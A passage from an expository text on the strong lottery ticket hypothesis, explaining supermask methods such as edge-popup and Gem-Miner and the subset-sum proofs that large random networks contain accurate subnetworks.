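| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 22.3% | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 23.7% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

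The best learned masks did slightly better than ordinary training on digits and came within two to three percentage points of it on photographs. Choosing the best sparsity for each mask gives the masks a small advantage, but not enough to explain a jump from 24% to 65% or more.

### Edge-popup

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the coin flips were holding this method back. A large network has so many masks that the search will probably never draw the same one twice, even if the probabilities stop changing, and this makes the gradients noisy. Their method, edge-popup, uses no coin flips:

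1. Give every weight a positive score, and freeze the weights at their random values.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 50%, and remove the others.
3. Run a batch of images through this subnetwork and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the scores of all the weights, including the removed ones.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 is difficult because a tiny change to a score usually leaves the same weights on top. The loss then doesn't change, so its true slope with respect to the score is zero and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Edge-popup gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which uses the real mask to compute the output but, when computing slopes, treats each mask entry as if it were the score itself. For a weight w that connects one neuron to another, the update is

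s ← s − η · g · w · z,

where s is the score, η is the learning rate, z is the output of the sending neuron and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving neuron's weighted sum. If the loss would fall when that sum rises, g is negative, and connections that raise the sum gain score.

Take the neuron with weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, inputs of 1 and a correct output of 0.8, and suppose that edge-popup has to keep two of the three weights. With starting scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it keeps the first two, and the output is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. The squared error is 2.25, and its slope g is 2 × (−0.7 − 0.8) = −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores change as follows:

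| Weight | Old score | Kept before? | Change in score | New score | Kept after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | yes | +0.15 | 0.75 | yes |
| −1.2 | 0.50 | yes | −0.36 | 0.14 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | no | +0.09 | 0.49 | yes |

Edge-popup has found the mask (1, 0, 1), which gives the right answer. The weight 0.3 could return only because edge-popup also updates the scores of removed weights.

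SNIP's score uses the same product, g · w · z, but SNIP computes it only once and ignores its sign, so it would have kept −1.2. Edge-popup uses the sign and recomputes the product each time the mask changes.

Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when one of a neuron's incoming connections replaces another, the loss on that batch falls if the loss is smooth enough and the change is small. A connection can overtake another only if its score rose relative to the other's, so swapping the two moves the neuron's sum in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, the swap raised the sum by 1.5 and removed the whole error. A swap that raised it by more than 3 would have overshot the target and increased the loss. The theorem also covers only the current batch, so it doesn't guarantee that the search ends at a good mask.

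### Depth, width, density and the random weights

On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues compared edge-popup with ordinary training in Conv-2, Conv-4, Conv-6 and a version with eight convolutional layers. They tested subnetworks that kept between 10% and 90% of the weights and averaged the results over five random starts. As the networks became deeper, the untrained subnetworks caught up with the trained full networks.

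Accuracy was best when the subnetwork kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. If it kept nearly all of them, it was close to the original random network, and if it kept very few, it had too few weights to perform well. Ramanujan and colleagues also pointed out that intermediate densities allow more possible masks. A layer with ten weights has 252 masks that keep five of them but only ten that keep nine. The number of masks is highest at a density of 50%, but 30% worked best on ImageNet, so the number of masks can't be the only factor.

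Widening the networks also closed the gap. In a sufficiently wide Conv-6, an untrained subnetwork with half of the weights was as accurate as the whole network after training. Keeping the same fraction of weights leaves more of them in a wider network, so Ramanujan and colleagues held the number of kept weights constant and widened only the network they were drawn from. Accuracy still rose, so having more candidate weights improved the subnetworks.

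Masking alone works much better when the random weights come from a suitable distribution. Ramanujan and colleagues mostly used two: a normal distribution whose spread depends on the number of inputs to the layer, and signed constants, in which every weight in a layer has the same size and a random sign. Accuracy dropped sharply with another common normal distribution, whose only difference from theirs is a spread smaller by a factor of √2. Removing weights also weakens the signals passing through a layer, and the researchers could offset this by first multiplying the spread by √(1/density), which is 1.8 at a density of 30%. This correction made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 but helped a lot on ImageNet.

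### A random network that matches a trained one on ImageNet

The largest test used Wide ResNet-50, which has 69 million weights and more channels per layer than ResNet-50. Edge-popup kept 30% of the weights, or 20.6 million. With signed constants as weights, this subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. A normally trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, also reached 73.3%.

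No weight in the Wide ResNet-50 changed, including those in the first and last layers. Other experiments with random networks often train a final layer, which could account for much of their success. Ramanujan and colleagues also froze the scales and shifts of the normalization layers at 1 and 0. These layers still use averages computed from the images, so some information about the data could enter the network that way.

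The trained ResNet-34 in this comparison is less than a third the size of the random network. The Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork is 4.8 points less accurate than the trained Wide ResNet-50, which reaches 78.1%. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the gap is 7.5 points (68.6% against 76.1%). When the random weights were drawn from a normal distribution with the usual spread, the subnetworks reached only 68.0% for Wide ResNet-50 and 61.7% for ResNet-50. Ramanujan and colleagues attributed the gap to networks that are practical to train on ImageNet having less spare capacity for the task than those used on CIFAR-10.

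### Bernoulli gates and double-scoring

Two methods from 2026 change how the search works. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, replaced the yes-or-no decision during the search with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies the frozen weight, and its value is

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)),

where training adjusts μ and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the gate varies smoothly over part of its range, gradient descent can follow its actual slope and does not need the straight-through estimator. The loss includes a penalty for each gate in proportion to its chance of being open. A gate with μ = 0.5 is open 84% of the time. At the end the noise goes away, and the network keeps the weights with μ above zero at full strength. This last step makes the result a true mask,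 since a gate left at 0.4 would have changed the size of its weight.

On CIFAR-10, Tsayag and Lindenbaum's method found an untrained subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 that reached 88% accuracy with 9.5% of the weights. They say edge-popup reaches the same accuracy with 50% of the weights, but they give no edge-popup result near 10%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Their ResNet-50 subnetwork reached 83.1% with 8.5% of the weights, while pruned ResNet-50 networks with trained weights reached almost 92% in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. On MNIST, Tsayag and Lindenbaum's method reached 96%, 11 points above a variant of edge-popup, but Zhou and colleagues had already reached 97.8% on the same network with learned masks and rescaled initial weights.

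Tsayag and Lindenbaum also tried vision Transformers, which apply the Transformer design to image patches. Swin-T reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half of its random weights, compared with 87.3% after full training. ViT-base reached 76% with a tenth of its weights. They describe these as the first strong lottery tickets in Transformers.

*Double-Scoring* addresses another weakness of edge-popup, which is that it must fix the density of each layer in advance. The right densities are hard to guess, and there are too many combinations to try them all, with more than 18 million for even a three-layer network with 950 weights. Double-scoring adds a dummy score for every real one and keeps the top half of the combined list. Suppose a layer has three weights with scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and three dummies with scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The top three are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the layer keeps two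 real weights. If the real scores fall during the search, dummies take more of the places and the layer becomes sparser. This rule allows any mask, because dummies can fill any places the real weights leave empty.

The main tests used FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The search used only 5,000 training examples. With a target of removing 90% of the weights, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%. But double-scoring doesn't hit its target exactly, and it had removed only 81.3%, so its subnetwork was nearly twice as large as edge-popup's. When double-scoring did remove 90% of the weights, it reached 78.0%, hardly better than edge-popup.

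Masks from IMP reached 64.2% accuracy when applied to the same untrained weights. IMP found these masks by training the weights, so they suited the initial values less well than masks fitted directly to those values. Random masks and SNIP masks stayed at about 9%, no better than guessing.

Double-scoring's main advantage is that it needs less tuning. In a sweep over densities, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%, while double-scoring's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across three random starts. Freezing the dummy scores made almost no difference (79.9% against 80.3%), so they seem to help by competing for places rather than by learning.

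*Double-Scoring* repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 in a convolutional network without normalization layers, so the averages in those layers could not have helped. At about 84% sparsity, again with 5,000 training images, double-scoring reached 46.7%, edge-popup 46.2% and IMP masks 41.7%. In a separate set of runs, edge-popup was about three points ahead. Supermasks don't depend on normalization, but untrained networks still do far worse on photographs than on clothing with so few training images.

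### Are supermasks also good starts for training?

Supermasks would support selection of a starting point, as well as strict selection, if subnetworks that work before weight training were also especially good places to start it. The first evidence was discouraging, because Zhou and colleagues' sign rule gave much better accuracy than magnitude pruning before training but slightly worse accuracy after it.

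Ramanujan and colleagues trained the weights of their ImageNet subnetworks and compared them with randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size. ResNet-50 reached 73.7% accuracy with the edge-popup mask and 73.5% with a random mask, and Wide ResNet-50 reached 76.9% and 76.5%. The edge-popup subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 was 73.3% accurate before training, but almost all of its lead over the random subnetwork disappeared once both were trained. They concluded that good performance at initialization does not explain winning tickets.

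Sreenivasan, Sohn and colleagues (2022) argued in *Rare Gems* that the problem was with edge-popup, not supermasks in general. They modified edge-popup in stages for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, keeping only 0.59% of the weights, and measured accuracy before and after weight training.

| Method | Before weight training | After weight training |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-popup | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| With one density for the whole network, not one per layer | 22.2% | 34.4% |
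| Also removing weights gradually | 31.6% | 63.5% |
| Also penalizing large scores | 19.7% | 63.7% |
| Gem-Miner | 45.3% | 66.2% |

Edge-popup normally cuts every layer to the same density from the beginning, which leaves small layers with very few weights. Sreenivasan and colleagues suspect this is the main reason edge-popup's subnetworks train badly. In the fourth row, accuracy before training fell by 12 points while accuracy after training stayed the same, so a supermask with higher accuracy before training does not always reach higher accuracy after it.

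Gem-Miner gives each weight a score between 0 and 1 and keeps the weights that score above one half. To make the network sparser, it adds a penalty on the scores and permanently removes the lowest-scoring weights every few epochs. With 1.4% of its weights, an untrained VGG-16 classified more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an untrained MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, classified about 85% correctly. Training the weights of a similar MobileNet-V2 subnetwork raised its accuracy from 84.6% to 87.4%.

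Gem-Miner's subnetworks also passed the control tests that SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow failed. A ResNet-20 subnetwork with 3.7% of the weights reached 83.4% accuracy after training. Shuffling the mask within each layer lowered this to 78.7%, and new initial weights lowered it to 78.6%, so both the connections and their initial values mattered. These subnetworks are better evidence than tickets rewound to a later step that a good start can exist at initialization, because the search found them before any weight had changed.

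These subnetworks did not match the full network. ResNet-20 reaches about 91.7% with all its weights, so a subnetwork with 83.4% accuracy is not a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense. The two groups that compared Gem-Miner with rewound IMP at a density of 1.4% disagree about which is better. Sreenivasan and colleagues report 77.9% for Gem-Miner and 74.5% for IMP. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* reuses the Gem-Miner figure but reports 80.9% for IMP rewound to step 3,000, and argues that supermask methods select subnetworks for immediate accuracy, not for how well they train. Gem-Miner is sensitive to its settings, and at densities of 20% to 50% it sometimes did worse than IMP.

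The FashionMNIST tests suggest that a supermask gives later training little benefit when the task is easy. With 90% of the weights removed, training brought double-scoring masks to 82.8%, edge-popup masks to 82.9%, random masks to 83.0% and IMP masks to 83.6%. At 50% sparsity, the edge-popup subnetwork was at 83.9% before its weights were trained and 83.7% after. It had little left to gain, since the full trained network reached 84.5%. But random masks ended up at about the same accuracy, so this small dataset can't show much about which masks make good starting points for training.

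### What strict selection costs

Choosing which weights to keep, without changing their values, can therefore reach 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet images that were not used to choose the mask. This matches the accuracy of a trained network, but the random network the method starts from is more than three times as large as the trained one.

Searching for a mask is also a form of training. Edge-popup learns one score per weight, and Ramanujan and colleagues trained the scores for 100 epochs, as long as they trained the weights in their comparisons. On FashionMNIST, edge-popup took 101 seconds, and IMP took 100 seconds for its five shorter training runs. For ResNet-20, Gem-Miner took 150 epochs to find its mask, compared with 2,850 for IMP, and training the subnetwork then took another 150. These methods still use gradient descent, but they update scores instead of weights, and the final scores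 determine only whether to keep each weight.

The finished network takes unusually little storage, as Zhou and colleagues noted, because anyone with the mask and the random seed that generated the initial weights can rebuild it exactly. This compactness doesn't carry over to running the network, since the ImageNet subnetwork uses almost as many weights as the trained ResNet-34.

Needing a larger network could matter less as networks grow. Ramanujan and colleagues expected even wider and deeper random networks to contain better subnetworks, because the number of possible subnetworks grows so quickly with width that one of them should come close to any trained network of a given size.

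## Why must a large random network contain a good subnetwork?

Ramanujan and colleagues used a short calculation to argue that wider random networks should contain better subnetworks. Let q be the probability that one particular subnetwork of a random network has weights close enough to those of a good trained network to be equally accurate. This probability is tiny but not zero. If the random network has S subnetworks of the right shape, the probability that none of them is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. With q at one in a million and S at ten million, that is about 0.00005, and S grows very quickly with the network's width.

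The formula would be exact if the S subnetworks were independent, but subnetworks of one network share weights. The neuron with weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3 has eight masks, and four of them keep the weight 0.5, so a different random value there would change all four. In the extreme case where all S subnetworks succeed or fail together, the probability that none works is 1 − q however large S is. The calculation also holds q fixed as the network widens, although the usual initializations draw smaller weights in wider networks. Ramanujan and colleagues offered the calculation as intuition about infinitely wide networks, not as a proof.

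We can repair the argument by counting only subnetworks that share no weights. Suppose the target has one hidden layer and 100 weights, and split the random network's hidden neurons into separate groups, each as large as the target's hidden layer. A random weight between −1 and 1 lands within 0.01 of its target about once in 100 draws, so a whole group matches with probability about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The random network would need about 10²⁰⁰ groups, so a useful proof has to match the target's weights one at a time.

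### The first theorem

Malach and colleagues found a way to do this. Their target F is a ReLU network with d inputs, l layers and n neurons per layer, and they make two assumptions about it:

- The weight matrix of every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1. This means that multiplying a vector by the matrix never makes the vector longer.
- In a layer where each neuron has m inputs, no weight is further from zero than 1/√m. With 100 inputs, every weight lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

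The random network G has 2l layers, and its weights are independent draws from the uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Choose an error ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1. If G is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ some mask turns it into a subnetwork G̃ for which

|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1.

A width polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ) suffices. The subnetwork keeps on the order of dn + n²l weights, about as many as the target has.

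The proof starts with a single weight. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.37. For any number a, a = max{a, 0} − max{−a, 0}, so

0.37x = max{0.37x, 0} − max{−0.37x, 0}.

Two hidden neurons can therefore approximate a weight of 0.37. One, with an input weight near 0.37 and an output weight near 1, handles positive x. The other, with an input weight near −0.37 and an output weight near −1, handles negative x. Suppose the random network contains a neuron with weights 0.36 and 0.99 and another with −0.38 and −0.99. If the mask removes all their other connections, x = 1 gives 0.36 × 0.99 ≈ 0.356 and x = −1 gives −0.376, close to the correct 0.37 and −0.37.

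Such neurons are rare because both weights have to be right at once. If each weight must be within 0.01 of its ideal value, Malach and colleagues' bound calls for about 212,000 hidden neurons for 99% certainty that both kinds are present. These neurons approximate one weight of the target with an error of at most 0.02.

A target neuron with s inputs needs a pair of hidden neurons for each of its weights. The errors in these weights add up, so each weight must be more accurate as s grows. A layer repeats the construction for each of its neurons. Each layer of the target takes two layers of the random network G, so G is twice as deep as the target.

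The last step bounds the error of the whole network. The spectral norm assumption means that no layer lengthens the vectors it receives, so errors from early layers don't grow in later ones. If each imitated layer adds an error of at most ε/l, the total is then at most ε. Without this assumption, if each layer could double the length of a vector, an error in the first of ten layers could be 512 times larger at the output.

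Written out, the width that the proof requires is about

64 · n² s³ l² / ε² · ln(2nsl/δ),

where s is now the larger of n and d. If the target has as many inputs as neurons per layer, doubling its width multiplies the required width by more than 32, and each additional decimal place of accuracy multiplies it by 100. The cause is that the proof looks for one random neuron that is already right, and the chance of finding one falls with the square of the permitted error. Nearly all of the random network goes to waste. The mask keeps at most four random weights for each weight of the target.

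### Adding random numbers together

A mask can approximate a target weight much more closely by keeping several random numbers, which the next neuron adds, than by keeping one. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the available random numbers are −0.62, 0.81, 0.27, −0.15 and 0.54. The best single number is 0.27, which misses by 0.10. Keeping 0.54 and −0.15 gives 0.39, which misses by 0.02.

Each number is either in the sum or out of it, so five numbers have 2⁵ = 32 subsets. Here they give only 28 different sums, because 0.27 + 0.54 = 0.81. Every target between −0.5 and 0.5 lies within 0.075 of one of these sums. If only single numbers were allowed, the worst target in that range, −0.385, would be 0.235 from the nearest one. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, so n numbers have 2ⁿ.

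The range of the sums also grows with n, but only in proportion to √n, so the sums become dense very quickly. The table gives approximate gaps between sums for random numbers between −1 and 1.

| Random numbers | Average gap between the numbers | Subsets | Average gap between sums near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 32 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1,024 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 0.000004 |

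These are averages, and the sums share numbers just as subnetworks share weights, so they could in principle cluster together and leave wide holes. The computer scientist George Lueker ruled this out in 1998. He proved that there is a constant C for which n independent uniform draws between −1 and 1 have the following property whenever

n ≥ C log(2 / min{ε, δ}).

Given enough random draws, with probability at least 1 − δ, every number between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of the sum of some subset of the same draws. Halving the error requires only a fixed number of extra draws, whereas finding a single draw close to the target would require twice as many draws in total.

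Lueker's proof is intricate, but Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, prove a related result by a method that makes the role of the shared numbers easier to see. Let Y be the number of subsets whose sum lands within ε of the target. A high average of Y does not guarantee a hit, because Y could be zero in 99 cases out of 100 and enormous in the last. But the probability of at least one hit is no smaller than

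(average of Y)² / (average of Y²),

and the average of Y² depends on how often two subsets hit together. Two subsets chosen at random usually differ in enough numbers to make their sums nearly independent. Pairs that overlap almost completely are too rare to matter. The ratio therefore stays above a fixed constant, and a few more draws raise the probability as high as desired.

### From random sums to random networks

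*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) uses Lueker's theorem in the proof of Malach and colleagues. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron contributes a random number, the product of its input and output weights. Neurons with positive input weights respond to positive x and the others to negative x, so the mask must keep two subsets of neurons, one for each sign of x.

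The product of two uniform numbers is not uniform, but Lueker's result also covers any distribution that contains a uniform one, meaning that a fixed share of its draws behave like draws from a uniform distribution. The normal distribution meets this condition, so the theorem also holds for normally distributed initial weights.

Pensia and colleagues reduced the width further by letting the neurons of a target layer share random hidden neurons. Suppose 20 hidden neurons receive only the first input, x₁. Each neuron in the target's next layer needs its own multiple of x₁, and pruning can produce that multiple by keeping a subset of the neuron's connections to those 20, because each connection has its own random weight. The required width then depends on the number of inputs to the layer and hardly at all on the number of neurons it feeds.

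For a target with width d and l layers whose weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1, a random network with 2l layers and a width of

C · d · log(d²l / min{ε, δ})

contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, an approximation with error at most ε. The second assumption of Malach and colleagues, the limit on individual weights, is gone. The guarantee is also stronger in another way, since a single random network contains approximations of all such targets at the same time.

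Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reached a logarithmic result by changing the random weights instead. They borrowed the idea from binary notation, which builds numbers from halves, quarters and eighths. If a random network has one weight near each of these sizes, a mask can approximate any number by keeping the right ones. Uniform draws rarely produce very small weights, so they used a distribution with density proportional to 1/|w|, under which a weight is equally likely to fall between any two successive powers of one half. Because random draws never hit those powers exactly, they made each size two-thirds of the previous one, which leaves enough overlap to correct the errors.

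This construction goes through the available sizes from largest to smallest and subtracts each one that fits into what remains of the target. For a target of 0.37, if the random weights that fit are 0.25, 0.07 and 0.03, the remainder falls to 0.12, then 0.05, then 0.02.

For a target network with ten layers of 100 neurons and an error and failure probability of 0.01, Orseau and colleagues calculated that the bound of Malach and colleagues requires up to 2 × 10¹⁵ hidden neurons per target weight, while their own bound requires at most 630. Their method also works without the limit on spectral norms. Errors can then grow at every layer, so the accuracy each weight needs becomes exponentially stricter with depth. But the number of neurons depends only on the logarithm of that accuracy, so in the same example it rises to no more than 2,450.

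The table compares the three results for a target with width d, d inputs and l layers, leaving out constant factors.

| Result | Width of the random network | Depth | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | (d⁵l²/ε²) · log(dl/δ) | 2l | uniform |
| Orseau and colleagues | d² · log(dl/ε) | 2l | density proportional to 1/\|w\| |
| Pensia and colleagues | d · log(dl/min{ε, δ}) | 2l | uniform, or any distribution containing it |

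The random network also doesn't need to be twice as deep as the target. According to *Partially Frozen Random Networks Contain Compact Strong Lottery Tickets* (2024), Rebekka Burkholz proved that it needs only one more layer than the target. Natale and colleagues note that this requires a quadratic increase in the ratio between the two networks' sizes.

### How small the random network can be

No cleverer proof could remove the logarithm, because there would not be enough masks. A random network with m weights has at most 2^m subnetworks. Pensia and colleagues considered all linear functions that turn d numbers into d numbers without lengthening any vector, and showed that this family contains roughly (1/2ε)^(d²) functions too different for one subnetwork to approximate two of them. The number of masks must be at least about that large, so m must be at least about

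d² · log₂(1/2ε).

The mask has to encode the target network's weights. Each mask entry holds one bit, and specifying a target weight to within ε takes about log₂(1/(2ε)) bits. For ε = 0.01, the random network must therefore have at least 5.6 times as many weights as the target, whatever distribution its weights come from.

For two-layer networks, this lower bound matches the width in Pensia and colleagues' theorem up to a factor logarithmic in d. For deeper networks, the minimum width is unknown. The bound applies to random networks that can approximate every function in the family, so a particular target with simple weights could need less width.

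### What sparsity costs

Subset sums allow the random network to be smaller, but the resulting strong lottery tickets are not sparse. Malach and colleagues' subnetworks contain about as many weights as the target, which is a minute fraction of the random network. A subset sum uses many random weights for each target weight. Natale and colleagues showed that when the random network is as small as Pensia and colleagues' theorem allows, nearly every subnetwork that works must keep a constant fraction of the random network's weights.

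Natale and colleagues asked how large the random network has to be if the mask may keep only a given share. They required every subset to have exactly k of the n numbers. There are about 2^(n·H(k/n)) such subsets, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. They proved that a subset of size k approximates a given target with at least a constant probability if

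n ≥ c · log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n),

and that no much smaller n would do for networks. Making the approximation hold for all targets with high probability adds another logarithmic factor.

If we ignore the slowly changing logarithm, the number of weights the random network needs is roughly proportional to 1/H. At a density of 10%, H is 0.47, so the network needs about twice as many weights as at 50%. At 1%, H is 0.08, and it needs about twelve times as many. But the subnetwork that remains at 1% is only about four times smaller than the one at 50%.

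The same curve is nearly flat in the middle. At densities of 30% and 70%, H is 0.88, close to its maximum of 1 at 50%. This fits the experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues, whose untrained subnetworks worked best in this range, although density also affects the strength of a layer's signals.

### Removing weights or whole neurons

These theorems all allow the mask to remove individual weights. Removing whole neurons would be more useful in practice, since ordinary hardware can skip a missing neuron but gains little from zeros scattered through a matrix. But removing only whole neurons is much weaker, as Malach and colleagues showed for networks with one hidden layer.

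A network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its hidden neurons' outputs. If the mask can only drop whole neurons, each remaining neuron keeps all its random input weights, so the mask selects among random features but can't change them. A random features model also keeps its hidden layer random, but training adjusts its output weights. Malach and colleagues proved that dropping neurons and training a random features model are equivalent. Whenever a random features model reaches a low error, a sufficiently wide random network contains a set of neurons that does so too, up to a rescaling of the output, and the reverse also holds. The difference in width is polynomial in both directions.

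Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir showed that a random features model cannot approximate even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of features or the size of their weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that matters. With 100 inputs, the typical cosine between the two is only about 0.1. A mask on individual weights needs only polynomial width, because it can build the required direction one input at a time, as in the proof above. It also allows far more choices, since weight pruning can mask a neuron with 100 inputs in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, while neuron pruning can only keep or remove it.

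Neuron pruning is still enough for some tasks. Malach and colleagues proved that a wide random network contains a set of neurons that fits any finite set of examples, under a mild condition on the data. The required width depends on the number of examples, not the number of inputs. They also gave a polynomial-time method for finding such neurons. It trains the output weights for several groups of random neurons, then keeps each neuron whose random output weight is already close to its trained value.

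*Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) extended the theory for convolutional networks to structured pruning, which removes weights in regular blocks. It uses a version of the subset-sum problem with random vectors, because the weights in a block must be kept or removed together. The result requires polynomial over-parameterization, whereas pruning single weights requires only a logarithmic factor.

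### Other architectures

The subset-sum step is easy to reuse because it concerns single weights, not the arrangement of the network around them. Later proofs cover convolutional and residual networks, networks with random biases, and many activation functions besides the ReLU. *A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) covers equivariant networks, whose internal responses change predictably when the input shifts or rotates. Convolutional networks are one example. These networks use the same weights at many positions, so masking separate entries of a layer's matrix would destroy the symmetry. The proof instead masks the coefficients from which each layer is built.

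The step still works when some randomly chosen weights must be removed and others must be kept, as *Partially Frozen Random Networks* shows by extending Burkholz's proof. Removing a number leaves fewer subsets to choose from, and forcing one to stay changes the sum the others have to reach. If 0.27 had to stay in the example, the best subset would be −0.62 + 0.81 + 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.31, which misses 0.37 by 0.06 instead of 0.02. Adding more random numbers makes up for the loss.

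A proof for transformers took longer. Their central component is attention, which lets each item in a sequence, such as a word, draw information from the others. Attention multiplies each item's vector by a query matrix and by a key matrix, and the inner product of one item's query with another's key determines how much information the first takes from the second. Approximating the query and key matrices separately fails because a mask on one random matrix can only keep each entry or set it to zero, and the earlier proofs needed two random matrices for each target matrix.

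Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that attention already provides pairs of matrices that are multiplied together. The inner product depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, so the random network can use both matrices to approximate that single product in the target. The value and output matrices, which carry the information, combine in the same way, so no additional layers are necessary.

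If the target has input dimension d and H attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism working side by side, a random layer with the same inputs and heads needs key and value dimensions on the order of

d · log(H · d^(3/2) / ε).

Transformers usually give each head only d/H dimensions, so the random layer is larger than an ordinary one by more than the logarithmic factor alone. Otsuka and colleagues also kept the error from growing with sequence length, which a simpler argument would not have done. In their synthetic experiments, the error fell exponentially as the hidden dimension increased. They extended the theorem to whole transformers without normalization layers, so it does not cover the vision transformers that Tsayag and Lindenbaum masked, which have such layers.

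Real computers store weights with limited precision, which makes an exact match possible. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) treats the random numbers as whole numbers between −M and M. Subsets can then sum to only a limited number of values, and once there are many more subsets than M, some subset is likely to hit the target exactly. In the paper's simulations, this happened when n reached about 1.5 log M. The analysis includes exact and approximate matching as limiting cases.

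Finding the subsets is also fast. It took about 33 minutes on one processor, without parallel computing, for a network the size of ResNet-50, with 25 million weights stored in 8 bits each. Pensia and colleagues needed 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores for a digit-recognition network with 397,000 weights, though their solver searched for the best subset for each weight. Both calculations start from known target weights, so the masks they produce approximate a network that someone has already trained.

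### Theory and experiment

The digit network had 500 hidden neurons and classified 97.19% of test images correctly. To approximate it, Pensia and colleagues gave a solver about 21 random numbers for each weight and allowed an error of 0.01. The solver used about nine per weight on average, and the resulting network was as accurate as the original.

The theorem itself requires more weights. For a target with two layers of 500 neurons, 500 inputs, and both ε and δ at 0.01, the logarithm in its bound is about 18. Each target layer becomes two random ones, so the random network has about 35C times as many weights as the target, where C is a constant that Pensia and colleagues did not calculate.

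The supermask experiments used much smaller networks. The Wide ResNet-50 of Ramanujan and colleagues has only 3.2 times as many weights as the trained ResNet-34 whose accuracy its subnetwork matched. That is below the 5.6 times that the lower bound requires at an error of 0.01, but it doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to networks that can be pruned to closely approximate any function in a large family on every input of length at most 1. The subnetwork only had to classify as many photographs correctly as ResNet-34 did, and it could compute a quite different function. Many subnetworks may meet that weaker requirement, and the theorems don't count them.

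Signed constants, the random weights that worked best in those experiments, also fall outside the theory, because their distribution has no uniform component. If n numbers are each either c or −c, they have 2ⁿ subsets, but the subset sums are all multiples of c and take only n + 1 different values. Twenty such numbers give 21 sums, while twenty uniform ones give about a million, so signed constants are poorly suited to approximating an arbitrary weight.

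The random network could be smaller if the target's weights took only a few values. Orseau and colleagues point out that when all weights and signals are Boolean, a random network needs only twice as many weights as its target. Edge-popup may be finding networks with similarly coarse weights when it searches among signed constants. If so, subset sums explain why very wide networks must contain good subnetworks, but not why edge-popup already finds one in a Wide ResNet-50.

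## Was the solution in the random network before the mask was found?

The results on supermasks seem to support a simple argument that learning can work by strict selection:

1. A large enough random network contains a subnetwork that solves the task.
2. Learning a mask changes none of the random weights.
3. So learning a mask only reveals a solution that was already in the network.

The theorems prove the first statement for very wide networks, and edge-popup found good subnetworks in networks of practical size. The second statement is true by design. The conclusion depends on what it means for a solution to be "in" a network. Some poets make poems by blacking out most of the words on a newspaper page. The words of the finished poem were on the page all along, in the right order, but so were many other poems and far more nonsense, and the poet had to find this one.

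### One random network contains wrong answers too

The neuron with weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3 gives eight different outputs under its eight masks when all its inputs are 1. One of them is 0.8, the right answer. If the right answer had been −0.9, the mask (0, 1, 1) would have produced it from the same three weights. The weights were drawn independently of the right answer, so they could only suit 0.8 better than −0.9 by luck.

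The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers every network of a given size at once, including networks that do the task badly. If we rearrange the ten outputs of a trained digit classifier so that, for example, it labels 3s as 8s, the new network has the same size and its weights meet the same conditions, so the theorem covers it too. The outputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, only one of which labels every digit correctly. A random network wide enough for the theorem very probably contains close approximations of all 3,628,800 versions.

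Malach and colleagues concluded from their theorem that masked random networks can approximate essentially any function if they are large enough, because neural networks in general can. The guarantee that a good subnetwork exists therefore comes from how many functions a large random network contains, and it doesn't depend on the task.

Pensia and colleagues rebuilt a trained digit-recognition network by selecting subsets of random numbers, and they fitted only the range of those numbers to the trained network. With different random numbers, their solver would have chosen different subsets and produced almost the same network. The random numbers therefore affected only which mask was needed to reproduce what the trained weights computed.

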